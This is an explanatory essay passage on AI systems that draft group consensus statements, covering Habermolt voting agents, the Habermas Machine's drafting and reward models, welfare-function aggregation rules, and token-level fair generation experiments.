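### Sending an AI instead

Some researchers want to remove the need for people to attend. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) discusses personal agents that could each vote for the citizen who controls it. Low, Duys and colleagues launched Habermolt, a public website that puts a version of this into practice (*HABERMOLT*, 2026). One of its creators, Michiel Bakker, also led the 2022 study.

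A Habermolt agent interviews its user and stores what it learns as a text file. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges it knows enough. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed consensus statements and may add one of its own. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent has done, and they get a weekly email with one of its recent actions to check. By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

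The opinions that agents wrote unprompted were rather alike. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion on a scale where 1 means the same in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.745 for agents acting alone and 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Agents with longer files on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison is a little uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more particular views to begin with. Still, as Low and colleagues suggest, the most likely explanation is that the model's own ideas about a topic were filling in for the user's.

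Users could have corrected this, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. Most of the other 83 probably never looked, though they may have been satisfied.

A small group of people writing for five minutes each can't cover as many questions as Habermolt's agents, but the opinions are their own. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) gives another reason for caution about using agents. In its experiment, groups with a high proportion of AI agents converged strongly on shared expressions, but these were more abstract and less informative than what people produced, and people resisted them less. An observer could mistake the result for ordinary consensus.

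### One-sided, mistaken and dishonest opinions

The quality of a consensus statement depends on the opinions behind it. In the speed-limit example, one participant mentioned fuel efficiency and pollution, and the final statement presented both as facts that the public should learn about. The claims were true, but the system didn't check them. If the participant had written something false, the drafting model could have copied it into a candidate statement in the same way. The reward model would then have predicted agreement from the person who believed it, and probably no objections from members who hadn't mentioned the subject, so the system would have returned the false claim to the group as a shared view, written as "we".

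Bakker and colleagues looked through their model's statements and found them broadly accurate, but they did not train the model for accuracy. Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed or harmful opinions may produce an ill-informed or harmful statement. They rightly add that citizens' assemblies share this weakness, although assemblies have expert witnesses partly for this reason.

When all five members of a group are already on the same side, as often happened in 2022, a statement can please them without mentioning the other side. Such a statement fairly describes what those five people think, but the system can't prevent readers from mistaking it for the public's view.

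Participants might also exaggerate. Suppose three members of a group would rate statement A at 5 and statement B at 4, and the other two would rate A at 4 and B at 5. A wins on total ratings, 23 to 22. If one of the two who prefer B writes a furious opinion, and the reward model predicts that this person would rate A at 1 and B at 7, B wins by 24 to 20, although nobody's real preference has changed. If the system uses only each person's ranking of the statements, the furious member still counts as one vote for B, and A wins by three to two. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes this vulnerability to exaggeration as a weakness of the welfare functions used in 2022.

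Neither study tested how much this matters in practice. Only the statement itself was at stake, so participants had little reason to lie. People negotiating a contract or a planning decision would have plenty of reason to, and rankings would prevent only some kinds of manipulation. A member could still invent a fact or submit several opinions under different names, which is much easier now that a language model can write them.

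## Drafting statements and predicting who will agree

After the members of a group write their opinions, the drafting model writes consensus statements and the reward model predicts who will agree with them. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues built both from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Teaching a model to draft

The original Chinchilla could only continue text, so the researchers gave it the opening of a document that a consensus statement would complete. This prompt described a citizens' jury that had to find consensus on various questions, gave one question and each juror's opinion, and ended where the jury's agreed view should appear. Chinchilla then wrote that view. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no finished examples for the model to imitate.

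The next version, few-shot prompting, put three examples in the prompt, one each with three, four and five opinions. The researchers worried that made-up examples might be unrepresentative, so they used real opinions and statements from the zero-shot sessions. They kept statements with an average quality rating above neutral, ranked them by how well their groups had received them, and picked at random from the top ten.

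Adding examples to the prompt hardly helped. In a direct comparison, the few-shot statement beat the zero-shot one 51.4% of the time. A prompted model could also contradict most of the group. When one group of four discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, three opposed a ban, but the few-shot model wrote in favour of one and listed four reasons.

Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements that it had written when prompted and that participants had selected. They thought examples from expert writers could also work, but found that many of the prompted statements were already good enough to train on.

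The paper's main text gives 6 out of 7 as the minimum average quality rating for a statement. According to the appendix, the cut-off was 5 for training examples, and 6 applied only to the separate set of statements that the researchers used to decide when to stop training. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it describes how they chose the number. A higher cut-off gives better examples but fewer of them, so they tried five values from 4 to 6, and 5 worked best.

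The first round of training used 1,525 statements. The researchers then ran new sessions with the fine-tuned model and collected another 2,355. They trained a fresh copy of Chinchilla on all 3,880. They stopped after two rounds because the second brought only a small improvement and collecting data was expensive.

The researchers shuffled the order of the opinions in the prompt on every pass through the training examples, so that no group member's opinion would count for more because it came first. Shuffling also varied each example slightly, so the model could go through the first set of examples about 14 times before it began to memorise them. They kept shuffling when they used the finished model, partly to get more varied drafts.

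Participants also rated how much they agreed with each statement, but Bakker and colleagues deliberately ignored those ratings when they chose examples for the drafting model. A statement can be clear and well argued whichever side it takes. If the researchers had kept only the statements with the highest agreement, the model would probably have learned which positions British participants usually accept, and favoured them even when writing for a group that disagreed. They wanted candidates that took different positions so that the reward model could choose among them.

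The fine-tuned system didn't always combine the participants' opinions. In an example picked at random from the divisive questions, five people discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices. Four were in favour, mostly with conditions, and one was firmly against. The system returned one supporter's opinion almost word for word, after an opening sentence that began "We believe". It kept a remark, in the first person singular, about not wanting the subsidy to look like "a handout to the idle". The four supporters may well have been happy to sign this statement, but it didn't offer the fifth participant a compromise.

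### Why 16 candidates

The finished model writes its 16 candidates while the participants wait. To make them differ, it chooses each word at random from the most likely options, which together make up about 80% of the probability.

InstructGPT's developers used their reward model to train the language model further. Bakker and colleagues instead preferred to draft many statements and pick one, because they could then change the formula that combines members' scores without retraining. They also cite work in which picking the best draft did about as well as further training.

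Some rough arithmetic shows what extra drafts are worth. Suppose that the candidates' true appeal to a group follows a bell curve. If the system picks the candidate with the highest predicted appeal, the expected gain over a single draft is

$$
\text{gain} = \rho \times \sigma \times m(n)
$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' appeal, ρ is the correlation between predicted and true appeal, and *m(n)* is how far the best of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve lies above the average. It is 0 for one draft, about 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few drafts, and doubling from 16 to 32 adds only about a sixth. ρ and σ matter just as much. If predictions correlate with real appeal at 0.5, half of the possible gain is lost, and if the drafts all take similar positions, there is little to gain.

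This may be why more drafts don't always help. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) ran a selection procedure like the Habermas Machine's with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and found no clear gain from adding drafts. Models rather than people scored the results, so this is weak evidence about real groups.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says the 2024 system did little to keep its candidates varied beyond avoiding exact duplicates, and argues that the candidates as a set should reflect the range of views in the group. Blair and Larson make the stronger objection that the drafting model has a form of control over the agenda, because members' predicted votes can only decide between the statements it wrote, and nobody can see why it wrote those. Players in the Democratic AI study were in a similar position,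 since they could not propose their own rules.

Blair and Larson's alternative applies the fairness rule during the writing. Each member has a stand-in, which can be a language model prompted with that member's opinion. The system builds the statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The stand-in for member *i* gives each possible next token a probability, π, and the member's score for a whole statement is

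$$
U_i = \sum_t \log \pi_i(\text{token}_t \mid \text{text so far})
$$

up to a constant factor. A search then looks for the statement whose lowest member score is as high as possible. In their tests, this left the least satisfied stand-in better off than the Habermas-style procedure did. Whether it would please the least satisfied person depends on how well a stand-in's probabilities match what that person would agree with.

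### Predicting one person's agreement

The reward model scores one candidate against one opinion at a time, so for a group of five and 16 candidates it makes 80 predictions. To build it, Bakker and colleagues started again from the original Chinchilla, added a final layer that turns its internal state into a single number, and retrained only that layer and the ones just before it.

The reward model's training data came from the same sessions. Each group of five rated six statements per question. The drafting model had written two from all five opinions, two from four and two from three, and nobody knew whose opinions it had left out. This gave the drafting model practice with different numbers of opinions. People also sometimes rated statements written without their opinions, which they were more likely to reject. If everybody had only seen statements that took their opinions into account,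 most ratings would probably have been mildly positive, and the reward model would have learned little about what puts people off.

The smoking question shows how ratings become training data. Its ratings come from an evaluation session, but the procedure would be the same for training ratings. The full system wrote the first statement, the fine-tuned model without selection wrote the second, and the few-shot model wrote the third.

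| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban in the home | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Ban only if children are present | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ban in the home | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The researchers paired up the statements each person rated and recorded which one in each pair the person preferred. Three statements make three pairs, and six make 15. The researchers then dropped every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less. Person 3, who wanted a ban, rated two of the statements 3 and 2, so they dropped that pair. The model is still trained on this person's preference for the outright ban over each of those two statements. Of the 12 pairs in the table, eight remain.

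Dropping near-ties makes sense because a one-point gap may only reflect someone's mood at the time. It also made training faster and produced a model that predicted preferences better, even when the researchers tested it on data that included pairs with one-point gaps.

The two rounds gave 6,639 and 3,795 pairs, or 10,434 in all. If the 1,028 reliable participants had each rated six statements on four questions, the 80% of questions set aside for training would have produced about 49,000 pairs. By that rough count, about four in five pairs were ties or near-ties, so participants usually seem to have found the statements about equally acceptable. The reward model learned only from the remaining pairs, which overlap because each statement can appear in up to five pairs for the same person. The model began to memorise these pairs before it had finished one pass through the data.

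Training then adjusts the scores to fit the preferences, with the same formula as OpenAI's reward model except that the scores also depend on the opinion. The penalty for each pair is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the preference the person actually had. Three of the four people preferred the no-ban statement to the outright ban. A model without their opinions as input would do best by scoring the no-ban statement 1.1 points higher for everyone, which means a 75% chance that any of them prefers it. Its penalty for person 3, who preferred the ban, would be 1.39, and further training on this pair could reduce that only by making the other three predictions worse.

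When it has the opinions, it can score the statements differently for each person. Suppose it scores the no-ban statement 2.5 points higher than the ban statement for person 2 and 1.5 points lower for person 3. It then gives person 2 a 92% chance of preferring no ban and person 3 an 82% chance of preferring the ban, and the penalty for person 3 falls to 0.20.

Because every pair compares two statements for the same person, adding 10 points to all of person 3's scores wouldn't change any probability. Training therefore determines how strongly someone prefers one candidate to another, but not whether person 3 likes the whole set more than person 2 does. This is harmless if the system adds up the members' scores, since every candidate gains the same 10 points. It could matter a good deal if the formula depends on the least satisfied member's score, because that requires comparing satisfaction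 between people.

### How accurate the predictions were

Bakker and colleagues tested the reward model on ratings from the evaluation sessions, which it had not seen in training. They measured how often the model picked the statement that a person had rated higher, and compared its accuracy with that of six simple rules. One rule always picked the longer statement. The other five picked the statement that shared more words or phrases with the person's opinion, using standard measures from research on summarising and translation. The reward model beat all six, and the second round of training improved its accuracy by about 1%.

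These baselines are weak. "Smoking should be banned in the home" and "smoking should not be banned in the home" share nearly all their words, so a rule based on word overlap can hardly tell a supporter's statement from an opponent's. A reward model trained on the same pairs without the opinions would have been a more informative comparison, because it would have shown how much of the accuracy came from the person's opinion and how much from what people generally like.

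The researchers also trained a second version of the whole system on a Chinchilla-style model with 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth the size of the large model, using the data they had already collected with the large one. In a new experiment, 224 participants rated statements from both fine-tuned systems and from prompted models of both sizes. A system wins a comparison if the group gives its statements a higher average agreement rating, and ties don't count.

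| Opponent | Fine-tuned 70 billion | Fine-tuned 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, 70 billion | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| Zero-shot, 70 billion | 82.0% | 75.9% |
| Few-shot, 1.4 billion | 87.2% | 85.9% |
| Zero-shot, 1.4 billion | 94.8% | 92.3% |

The large fine-tuned system beat the small one 59.4% of the time. Size helped, but for this task fine-tuning on a few thousand well-chosen examples helped more, since the small fine-tuned model was much better than a prompted model 50 times larger.

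The small model had an advantage, however, because it learned from statements the large model had written. On its own, it could barely do the task. Given the opinions about house prices without any examples, it wrote that the result showed acceptance of the government's policies and was an accomplishment for the prime minister. It would have needed many more sessions to produce enough good training statements. Bakker and colleagues suggest generating the first data with a large prompted model and then fine-tuning a small one.

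The evidence is mixed on which of the two trained models matters more. In the main 2022 evaluation, fine-tuning the drafting model raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49% compared with few-shot prompting. Picking the best of 16 candidates with the reward model raised them by a further 13%. On unfamiliar topics the two gains were closer, at 42% and 30%. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that when Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the 2024 system one at a time, predicting and combining the members' rankings contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. The later reward model was trained on data from more people, which may explain the change, but the later system also differed in several other ways.

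### The 2024 reward model and its test against Gemini

For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues kept the 70-billion-parameter drafting model but used a reward model of only 1.4 billion. This is sensible because, for a group of five, the reward model runs 80 times and the drafting model 16. They fine-tuned the drafting model on well-rated statements from 578 groups discussing 1,630 questions. *habermas machine*, a forum post that summarises the work and its supplement, describes three rounds of roughly 5,000 examples, with the same quality cut-off of 5.

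The larger change was that participants ranked four statements from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into six pairs and fitted scores to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that uses the same formula as the 2022 reward model. The reward model also learned to predict whether the person would give the statement a high or a low rating for quality. Its output no longer had to measure how much a person agreed, since the system used the scores only to rank the 16 candidates for each member.

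Rankings avoid the problem that people use a seven-point scale differently. But they don't record how strong a preference is, so the researchers could no longer discard weak preferences. If a person is nearly indifferent between their second and third choices, that pair still counts as much as any other.

Tessler and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned reward model with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model with no special training for the task. According to the forum post, the test covered predicting people's rankings, not drafting statements. Gemini read the question and a person's opinion, and the researchers obtained a ranking in two ways. In one, they ranked the candidate statements by how probable their wording was under Gemini, on average per token. In the other, they showed Gemini all the candidates and asked for a ranking. Both methods beat chance but did significantly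 worse than the fine-tuned model, for individuals and for whole groups.

The forum post calls the first method strange and its failure unsurprising. The probability of a text depends on how ordinary its wording is as well as on whose opinion comes before it, so a bland statement can score well with everybody. Blair and Larson's method has the same problem because its stand-ins score statements in much the same way, so it may be fair to the stand-ins but not to the people they represent.

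Asking directly for a ranking is a more reasonable test, and Gemini did worse than the reward model on that too. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* attributes the result mainly to fine-tuning on people's actual preferences. The reward model also had the advantage of training on statements from earlier versions of the same drafting model, rated by people from the same crowdsourcing site.

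### Whether newer models need this training

Gemini 1.5 Pro is now well out of date, so its loss shows little about how the models of 2026 would do. Tessler and colleagues have published their questions and the ratings and rankings they collected, so anyone could cheaply rerun the ranking test with a current model to find out whether the fine-tuning is still worthwhile.

Newer systems often rely on prompts alone. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system that produces several statements for a large population. It uses one prompt to judge how far a user would agree with a statement and another to write a statement for a chosen group. The drafting prompt asks for a short, strong opinion with a single clear stance, and warns against lists of viewpoints. These instructions would exclude the lone "I wouldn't want" in the house-price statement only by chance, but they would prevent the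 vague summary that an untrained model might otherwise write. On the Habermolt website, each user's agent ranks consensus statements using a text file about the user, so it also does the job of a reward model without the training.

Evidence on how well this works with real people is thinner. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compared three general-purpose models, ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba, as drafters of consensus proposals in Greek-language discussions of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. ChatGPT 4.0 consistently wrote proposals close to the participants' initial positions, as measured by cosine similarity, which scores how alike two texts are. In 2022, the reward model predicted agreement better than six rules, including a simple version of that measure, so closeness to the participants' texts is a poor substitute for asking them whether they agree.

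The most recent figures, from *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), are for a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Two of the researchers each did this for 204 comparisons, as did OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The model's choice matched a researcher's 73.5% of the time. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did not do reliably better.

The two researchers agreed with each other on 142 of the 204 comparisons, or about 70%, so the model matched them about as well as they matched each other. Where they agreed, the model picked their answer 84% of the time. Where they disagreed, a larger model can't do much better if it doesn't know which of the two people it is predicting. Two researchers judging answers are very different from five strangers judging a paragraph on immigration, but the result suggests that current models are limited less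 by their general ability than by how much information they have about the individual. The DeepMind systems have one paragraph that each person wrote in five minutes.

If so, fine-tuning would help only to a limited extent, and it might be better to ask people for more information. Besides clarifying questions, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests showing members the predictions made on their behalf so that they can correct them. It also proposes that the system work with a range of possible preferences for each person instead of a single best guess. That would help people whose views are hard to predict, though according to the essay it can't remove a bias in the reward model itself.

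*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers how much each person would like each statement, whereas other systems ask people directly. The reason for predicting preferences is mostly practical. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged about 126 words, so a member judging all 16 candidates would have to read about 2,000 words per question, and then do it again after the revision. The 2024 procedure is a compromise in which the reward model selects a few statements and the members rank them.

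## Choosing a statement with a welfare function

After the reward model scored 16 candidates for each of five members, Bakker and colleagues used a welfare function to combine each candidate's five scores into a group score. The system returned the candidate with the highest group score. The Democratic AI study had combined preferences by majority vote, which records only which option each person prefers. A welfare function also takes account of how strongly they prefer it, so somebody has to decide how to weigh one member's satisfaction against another's.

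### One formula, three rules

Write *u* for a member's predicted agreement with a candidate and *n* for the number of members. The group score is

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number α, which can be zero or more, measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 both exponents equal 1 and *W* is the plain average, which gives the utilitarian rule. At α = 1 the outer exponent would divide by zero, but as α approaches 1, *W* approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. This gives the Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash. As α grows without limit, *W* approaches the lowest score. This gives the Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to judge a society by how its worst-off members fare.

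In between, α sets how much more a small improvement adds to *W* when it goes to a dissatisfied member rather than a satisfied one. An extra tenth of a point adds to *W* in proportion to *u* raised to the power −α. At α = 0 it adds the same amount for every member. At α = 1 it adds three times as much for a member at 2 as for a member at 6, and at α = 2 nine times as much.

Bakker and colleagues took the formula from a textbook by the economist Hervé Moulin. They note that any welfare function meeting six desirable conditions belongs to this family. One condition is that a member who is indifferent between two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies the same family to deciding when an AI tool should ask its user a question before answering.

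Once Bakker and colleagues had a reward model, they also varied α while collecting training data. They drew values at random and showed participants the winning statements under different values, so that the data would cover the whole range of rules.

### Five people and three candidates

Suppose that the reward model predicts these scores, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Candidate | Members' scores | Average (utilitarian) | Geometric mean (Nash) | Lowest (Rawlsian) |
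|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 6, 1 | **5.6** | 4.60 | 1 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 | 4.57 | **4** |
| C | 7, 6, 6, 5, 2 | 5.2 | **4.79** | 2 |

The utilitarian rule picks A, which four people like a great deal and one strongly rejects. The Rawlsian rule picks B, which nobody rejects but nobody likes much. The Nash rule picks C. Moving from A to C lowers the first four members' total score by three points and raises the fifth member's score by only one, so the average falls. But that point doubles the fifth member's score, which raises the product of the scores by more than the other losses lower it.

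The welfare function selects A for α up to about 0.76, C from there to about 1.45, and B above that. These are fairly ordinary values of α, so a designer can protect the least satisfied member without ignoring everyone else.

### What the scores have to mean

The formula only works in general if every score is positive. For example, the Nash rule multiplies the scores, so a candidate that two members each score at −3 would get 9 and beat a candidate that both score at 2, which would get 4. The average and the minimum still work when scores are negative.

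People's ratings run from 1 to 7, but the reward model's last layer can output any number, including zero or a negative one. Bakker and colleagues describe no step that makes the predictions positive before the formula uses them. They may well have had one, since it is easy to add, but the choice of step affects the result. Suppose every score in the example were one point higher, on a scale from 2 to 8. The Nash rule would then pick A (with a product of 7,168) instead of C (7,056), although nobody's opinion has changed. The utilitarian and Rawlsian choices would stay the same.

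The other requirement is that scores be comparable between people. Bakker and colleagues assume this "for simplicity". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, by several of the same researchers, later called it a "questionable assumption". One person's 6 may express the same feeling as another's 5, and there would be no way to tell from the data.

The three rules depend on this assumption in different ways:

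| Change to one member's scores | Utilitarian | Nash | Rawlsian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same amount to all of them | choice stays the same | choice can change | choice can change |
| Multiply all of them by the same positive number | choice can change | choice stays the same | choice can change |

The first row matters most here because the reward model was trained on pairs of statements, which doesn't fix the overall level of each person's scores. Raising or lowering all of one person's scores by the same amount doesn't change which statement the utilitarian rule picks, but it could make the Rawlsian rule treat the wrong person as the worst off.

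### Arguments for and against each rule

The economist John Harsanyi and Rawls used the same thought experiment, in which you choose a rule without knowing which member of the group you will be. Harsanyi concluded that you should choose the rule with the best average outcome, because you are equally likely to be anyone, while Rawls concluded that you should make the worst position as good as possible. In the example, A gives you four chances in five of a statement you like and one chance in five of one you strongly reject, while B guarantees one you can tolerate. Many people would probably gamble on A for a paragraph about speed limits, but not for a decision that could make them lose their home.

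The utilitarian rule counts everybody equally and uses all the information in the scores. Critics object that a few people with extreme scores can outweigh everyone else, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. A seven-point scale limits this because scores must fall between 1 and 7, but the reward model's outputs have no such limits.

The Nash rule comes from bargaining theory, which studies what two parties would agree to if either could walk away. It multiplies together the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. This suits a consensus statement, whose purpose is agreement, but using it requires deciding what "no deal" is worth. If "no deal" is worth a neutral rating of 4, A and C leave the fifth member worse off than having no statement, and only B leaves nobody worse off. The Nash rule picked C above because a scale starting at 1 implicitly treats "no deal" as worse than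 strong disagreement. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, two philosophers who prefer the sum, also object that the product is too conservative.

The Rawlsian rule suits a text that begins "we believe", because a statement that one member strongly rejects is a weak consensus. However, Rawls was writing about how institutions distribute things like rights and income, which matter much more than whether someone dislikes a paragraph. The rule also considers only the least satisfied member. If one member would rate every candidate 1 or 2, small differences in that member's scores decide the outcome, and the other four members' ratings have no effect. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes a softer version, which sorts members from least to most satisfied and gives each one less weight than the one before.

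Philosophers have mostly argued about these rules from their own intuitions. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) told American participants that a health department had three proposals, each affecting three equal-sized groups, and asked which was "the best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal would save the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, and another would save each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the second has a much larger product.

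When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. This result is weaker than it looks, because when both favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers picked it, and guessing would give 33%. Adding charts fixed this problem, and 67% to 76% of answers then matched the product when the two favoured different proposals. Participants also preferred the product to the Rawlsian minimum.

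This is decent evidence that many people's idea of compromise roughly matches the Nash rule. But the participants were dividing benefits among strangers, and nobody asked them to endorse anything themselves. The amounts also ranged from 1 to 101, so one group's benefit could be about a hundred times another's. On a seven-point scale the largest possible ratio is 7, so the product has much less room to differ from the sum.

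### The 2022 experiment

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule made a difference to real groups. They used the fine-tuned drafting model and the reward model to produce statements selected under each of the three rules, and the groups rated all of them. They then calculated the average, product (Nash) and minimum of each statement's ratings. If the method worked as intended, the utilitarian statements would have the highest averages, the Nash statements the highest products, and the Rawlsian statements the highest minimums.

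None of the three rules had the expected advantage. The researchers compared three pairs of rules on three measures, and in eight of the nine comparisons the 95% confidence interval included an even split. In the ninth, utilitarian statements did better than Rawlsian ones on the rating of the least satisfied member, which the Rawlsian rule is supposed to maximise.

That exception may be due to chance, since one false positive among nine comparisons at the 95% level wouldn't be surprising. The null result also isn't strong evidence that the rules are equivalent. The paper doesn't report how many people took part in this experiment, but subtracting the participants in the other evaluations from the total leaves 291, or roughly 60 to 70 groups. The comparison of large and small models had 224 participants, and its confidence intervals extended about seven percentage points either way. An experiment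 of similar size could easily miss a real advantage of a few points.

Bakker and colleagues used the utilitarian rule for their main results to make them easier to interpret. They could not show that different welfare functions lead to different behaviour. Their 2022 study showed that selecting a statement by predicted agreement helps, but not that a designer can control whom the system favours by choosing the welfare function.

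### Why the rules might have come out the same

The researchers attribute this to the utilitarian rule already helping the least satisfied members, which left the other rules little to add. Other results in the paper support this explanation. Picking the candidate with the best predicted average also raised the lowest rating in the group. In groups that started out divided, everyone at least somewhat agreed with a statement picked this way in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for a single draft from the same model.

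This could happen if four members would rate nearly every candidate 5 or 6. The averages would then differ mainly because of the fifth member, and the candidate with the best average would usually be the one that member dislikes least. The pattern is similar for the question about smoking in the home. All four members rated the statement against a ban above the one for a ban only around children, so every rule ranks the statement against a ban higher.

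There are at least three other explanations. First, the candidates may have been too similar. All 16 came from one model reading the same opinions, and if they all took much the same position, no rule could find a better compromise among them. Even with varied options, the rules often give the same result. In scenarios that Moore and colleagues generated at random, with three options and three groups, the sum and the product gave different results 17% of the time. In three existing data sets, the figure ranged from 0.7% to 15%.

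These frequencies also show that the effect would be hard to detect. If two rules chose differently in 17% of rounds, and the right rule won 70% of those on its own measure and half of the rest, its overall win rate would be only about 53%, which an experiment of this size couldn't distinguish from 50%. The system also seems to have drawn a new batch of drafts for each rule, in which case some of the variation between the statements didn't come from the rules.

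Another possibility is that the reward model was too inaccurate, which would hurt the Rawlsian rule most. Errors for different people partly cancel in an average. If the errors for five members are independent and equally large, the error in the average is about 45% of the error for one person. The minimum depends on whichever member has the lowest prediction, so its error is larger, at about 67% of one person's if all five members are actually equally satisfied and close to 100% if one is clearly the least satisfied. The predicted average might then be a better guide to the lowest rating than the predicted minimum, which would explain the unexpected direction of the result.

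The reward model also gives a single best guess of each person's rating. Suppose four members would certainly rate two statements 5. The fifth would certainly rate the first statement 4, but is equally likely to rate the second 1 or 7. The best guess for the fifth member is 4 in both cases, so a Rawlsian rule scores the statements equally, although the expected lowest rating is 4 for the first and 3 for the second. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests taking this uncertainty into account, and also using "robust aggregation", whose results a few bad predictions can't easily change.

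Finally, the groups may have been too small. In a group of five, raising one member's score from 1 to 4 raises the average by 0.6, so a lone dissenter can affect the choice even under the utilitarian rule. In a group of 100, the same change would raise the average by only 0.03. The three rules should therefore lead to different choices more often in large groups, where a minority also most needs protection.

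The 2022 data can't separate these explanations, because participants rated only the statements that the system had selected. An experiment could do so by having some groups rate all 16 candidates, which would take them longer. The researchers could then apply each rule to the real ratings as well as to the predictions:

| Explanation | What the ratings of all 16 candidates would show |
|---|---|
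| The utilitarian rule already helps the least satisfied member | Lowest ratings vary a lot, but the candidate with the best average nearly always has one of the best lowest ratings |
| The candidates are too similar | No candidate has a much better lowest rating than the others |
| The reward model is too inaccurate | The rules pick different statements when applied to the real ratings, but the predictions miss those statements |
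| The groups are too small | The rules mostly agree in groups of five and disagree more often in larger groups |

A follow-up could then use only the rounds in which the rules disagree. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) does something like this with language models that make recommendations to groups. It constructs preferences so that adding up the scores leads to one option and protecting the least satisfied member leads to another. It first checks that each model can apply both rules when told to, so that a failure to follow a rule isn't mistaken for a preference against it.

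It would also help to separate groups by the kind of disagreement they have. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), a user study of group recommendations, found no overall effect of the aggregation rule on how fair people thought the result was, but the effect depended significantly on the make-up of the group. In groups containing a minority, people were more satisfied when a language model chose the rule to suit the group than when majority rule was used. The 2022 experiment pooled groups with a lone dissenter, evenly divided groups and groups with no real disagreement, so its overall average could have hidden a similar pattern.

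### Building the rule into the writing

A better rule for choosing among candidate statements won't help much if the candidates are too similar. Blair and Larson instead apply the rule while the statement is being written, using language models that stand in for the group's members and score a text by how probable its words are.

For a single statement, they use the Rawlsian rule. There are too many possible texts to check them all, so they try two shortcuts. Beam search keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step and extends them. Finite lookahead considers every continuation of a few tokens, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats.

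They measured the results by perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and 10 means that the tokens had a typical probability of about one in ten. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the stand-in that found it most surprising, so lower is better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine data, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores were:

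| Method | Worst stand-in's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts, chosen by the same measure | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The ranking is less impressive than it looks, because beam search was designed to minimise roughly the same number that the researchers used to grade it. The original Habermas Machine statements came from Chinchilla, a different model trained to please people, so there was no reason to expect them to do well on this test.

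A second set of experiments, in the appendix, used five questions and a different small model, Gemma 2 9B. This time Blair and Larson graded the statements by Gemma's own perplexity, by Llama's, and by asking GPT-4.1 to rank the six statements from each member's point of view. The last column gives the average of the worst rank that a statement received from any member.

| Method | Gemma's perplexity | Llama's perplexity | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
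|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Writing 50 drafts and picking one by the Rawlsian rule did best on all three measures. This is essentially the 2022 method with more drafts and a different scorer. Beam search did nearly as well when Gemma graded its own statements but fell behind when another model graded them, which suggests that it partly exploited Gemma's quirks. Widening the search didn't reliably help, and keeping eight partial statements was worse than keeping four on every measure.

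One beam search statement flatly contradicted two of the group's five members. The question was whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. Two members said yes, two said no, and one thought that Western countries were doing comparatively well. The statement opened, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy." On this question, beam search had an average perplexity of 3.22, compared with 8.57 for the best of four drafts.

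Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a single word that reverses the meaning raises it very little. If a stand-in gave the word "not" a probability of one in a thousand in a 45-token statement, the perplexity would rise by only about 17%. Any of the stand-ins could easily have predicted the rest of the statement, which was that people should uphold the principles of democracy.

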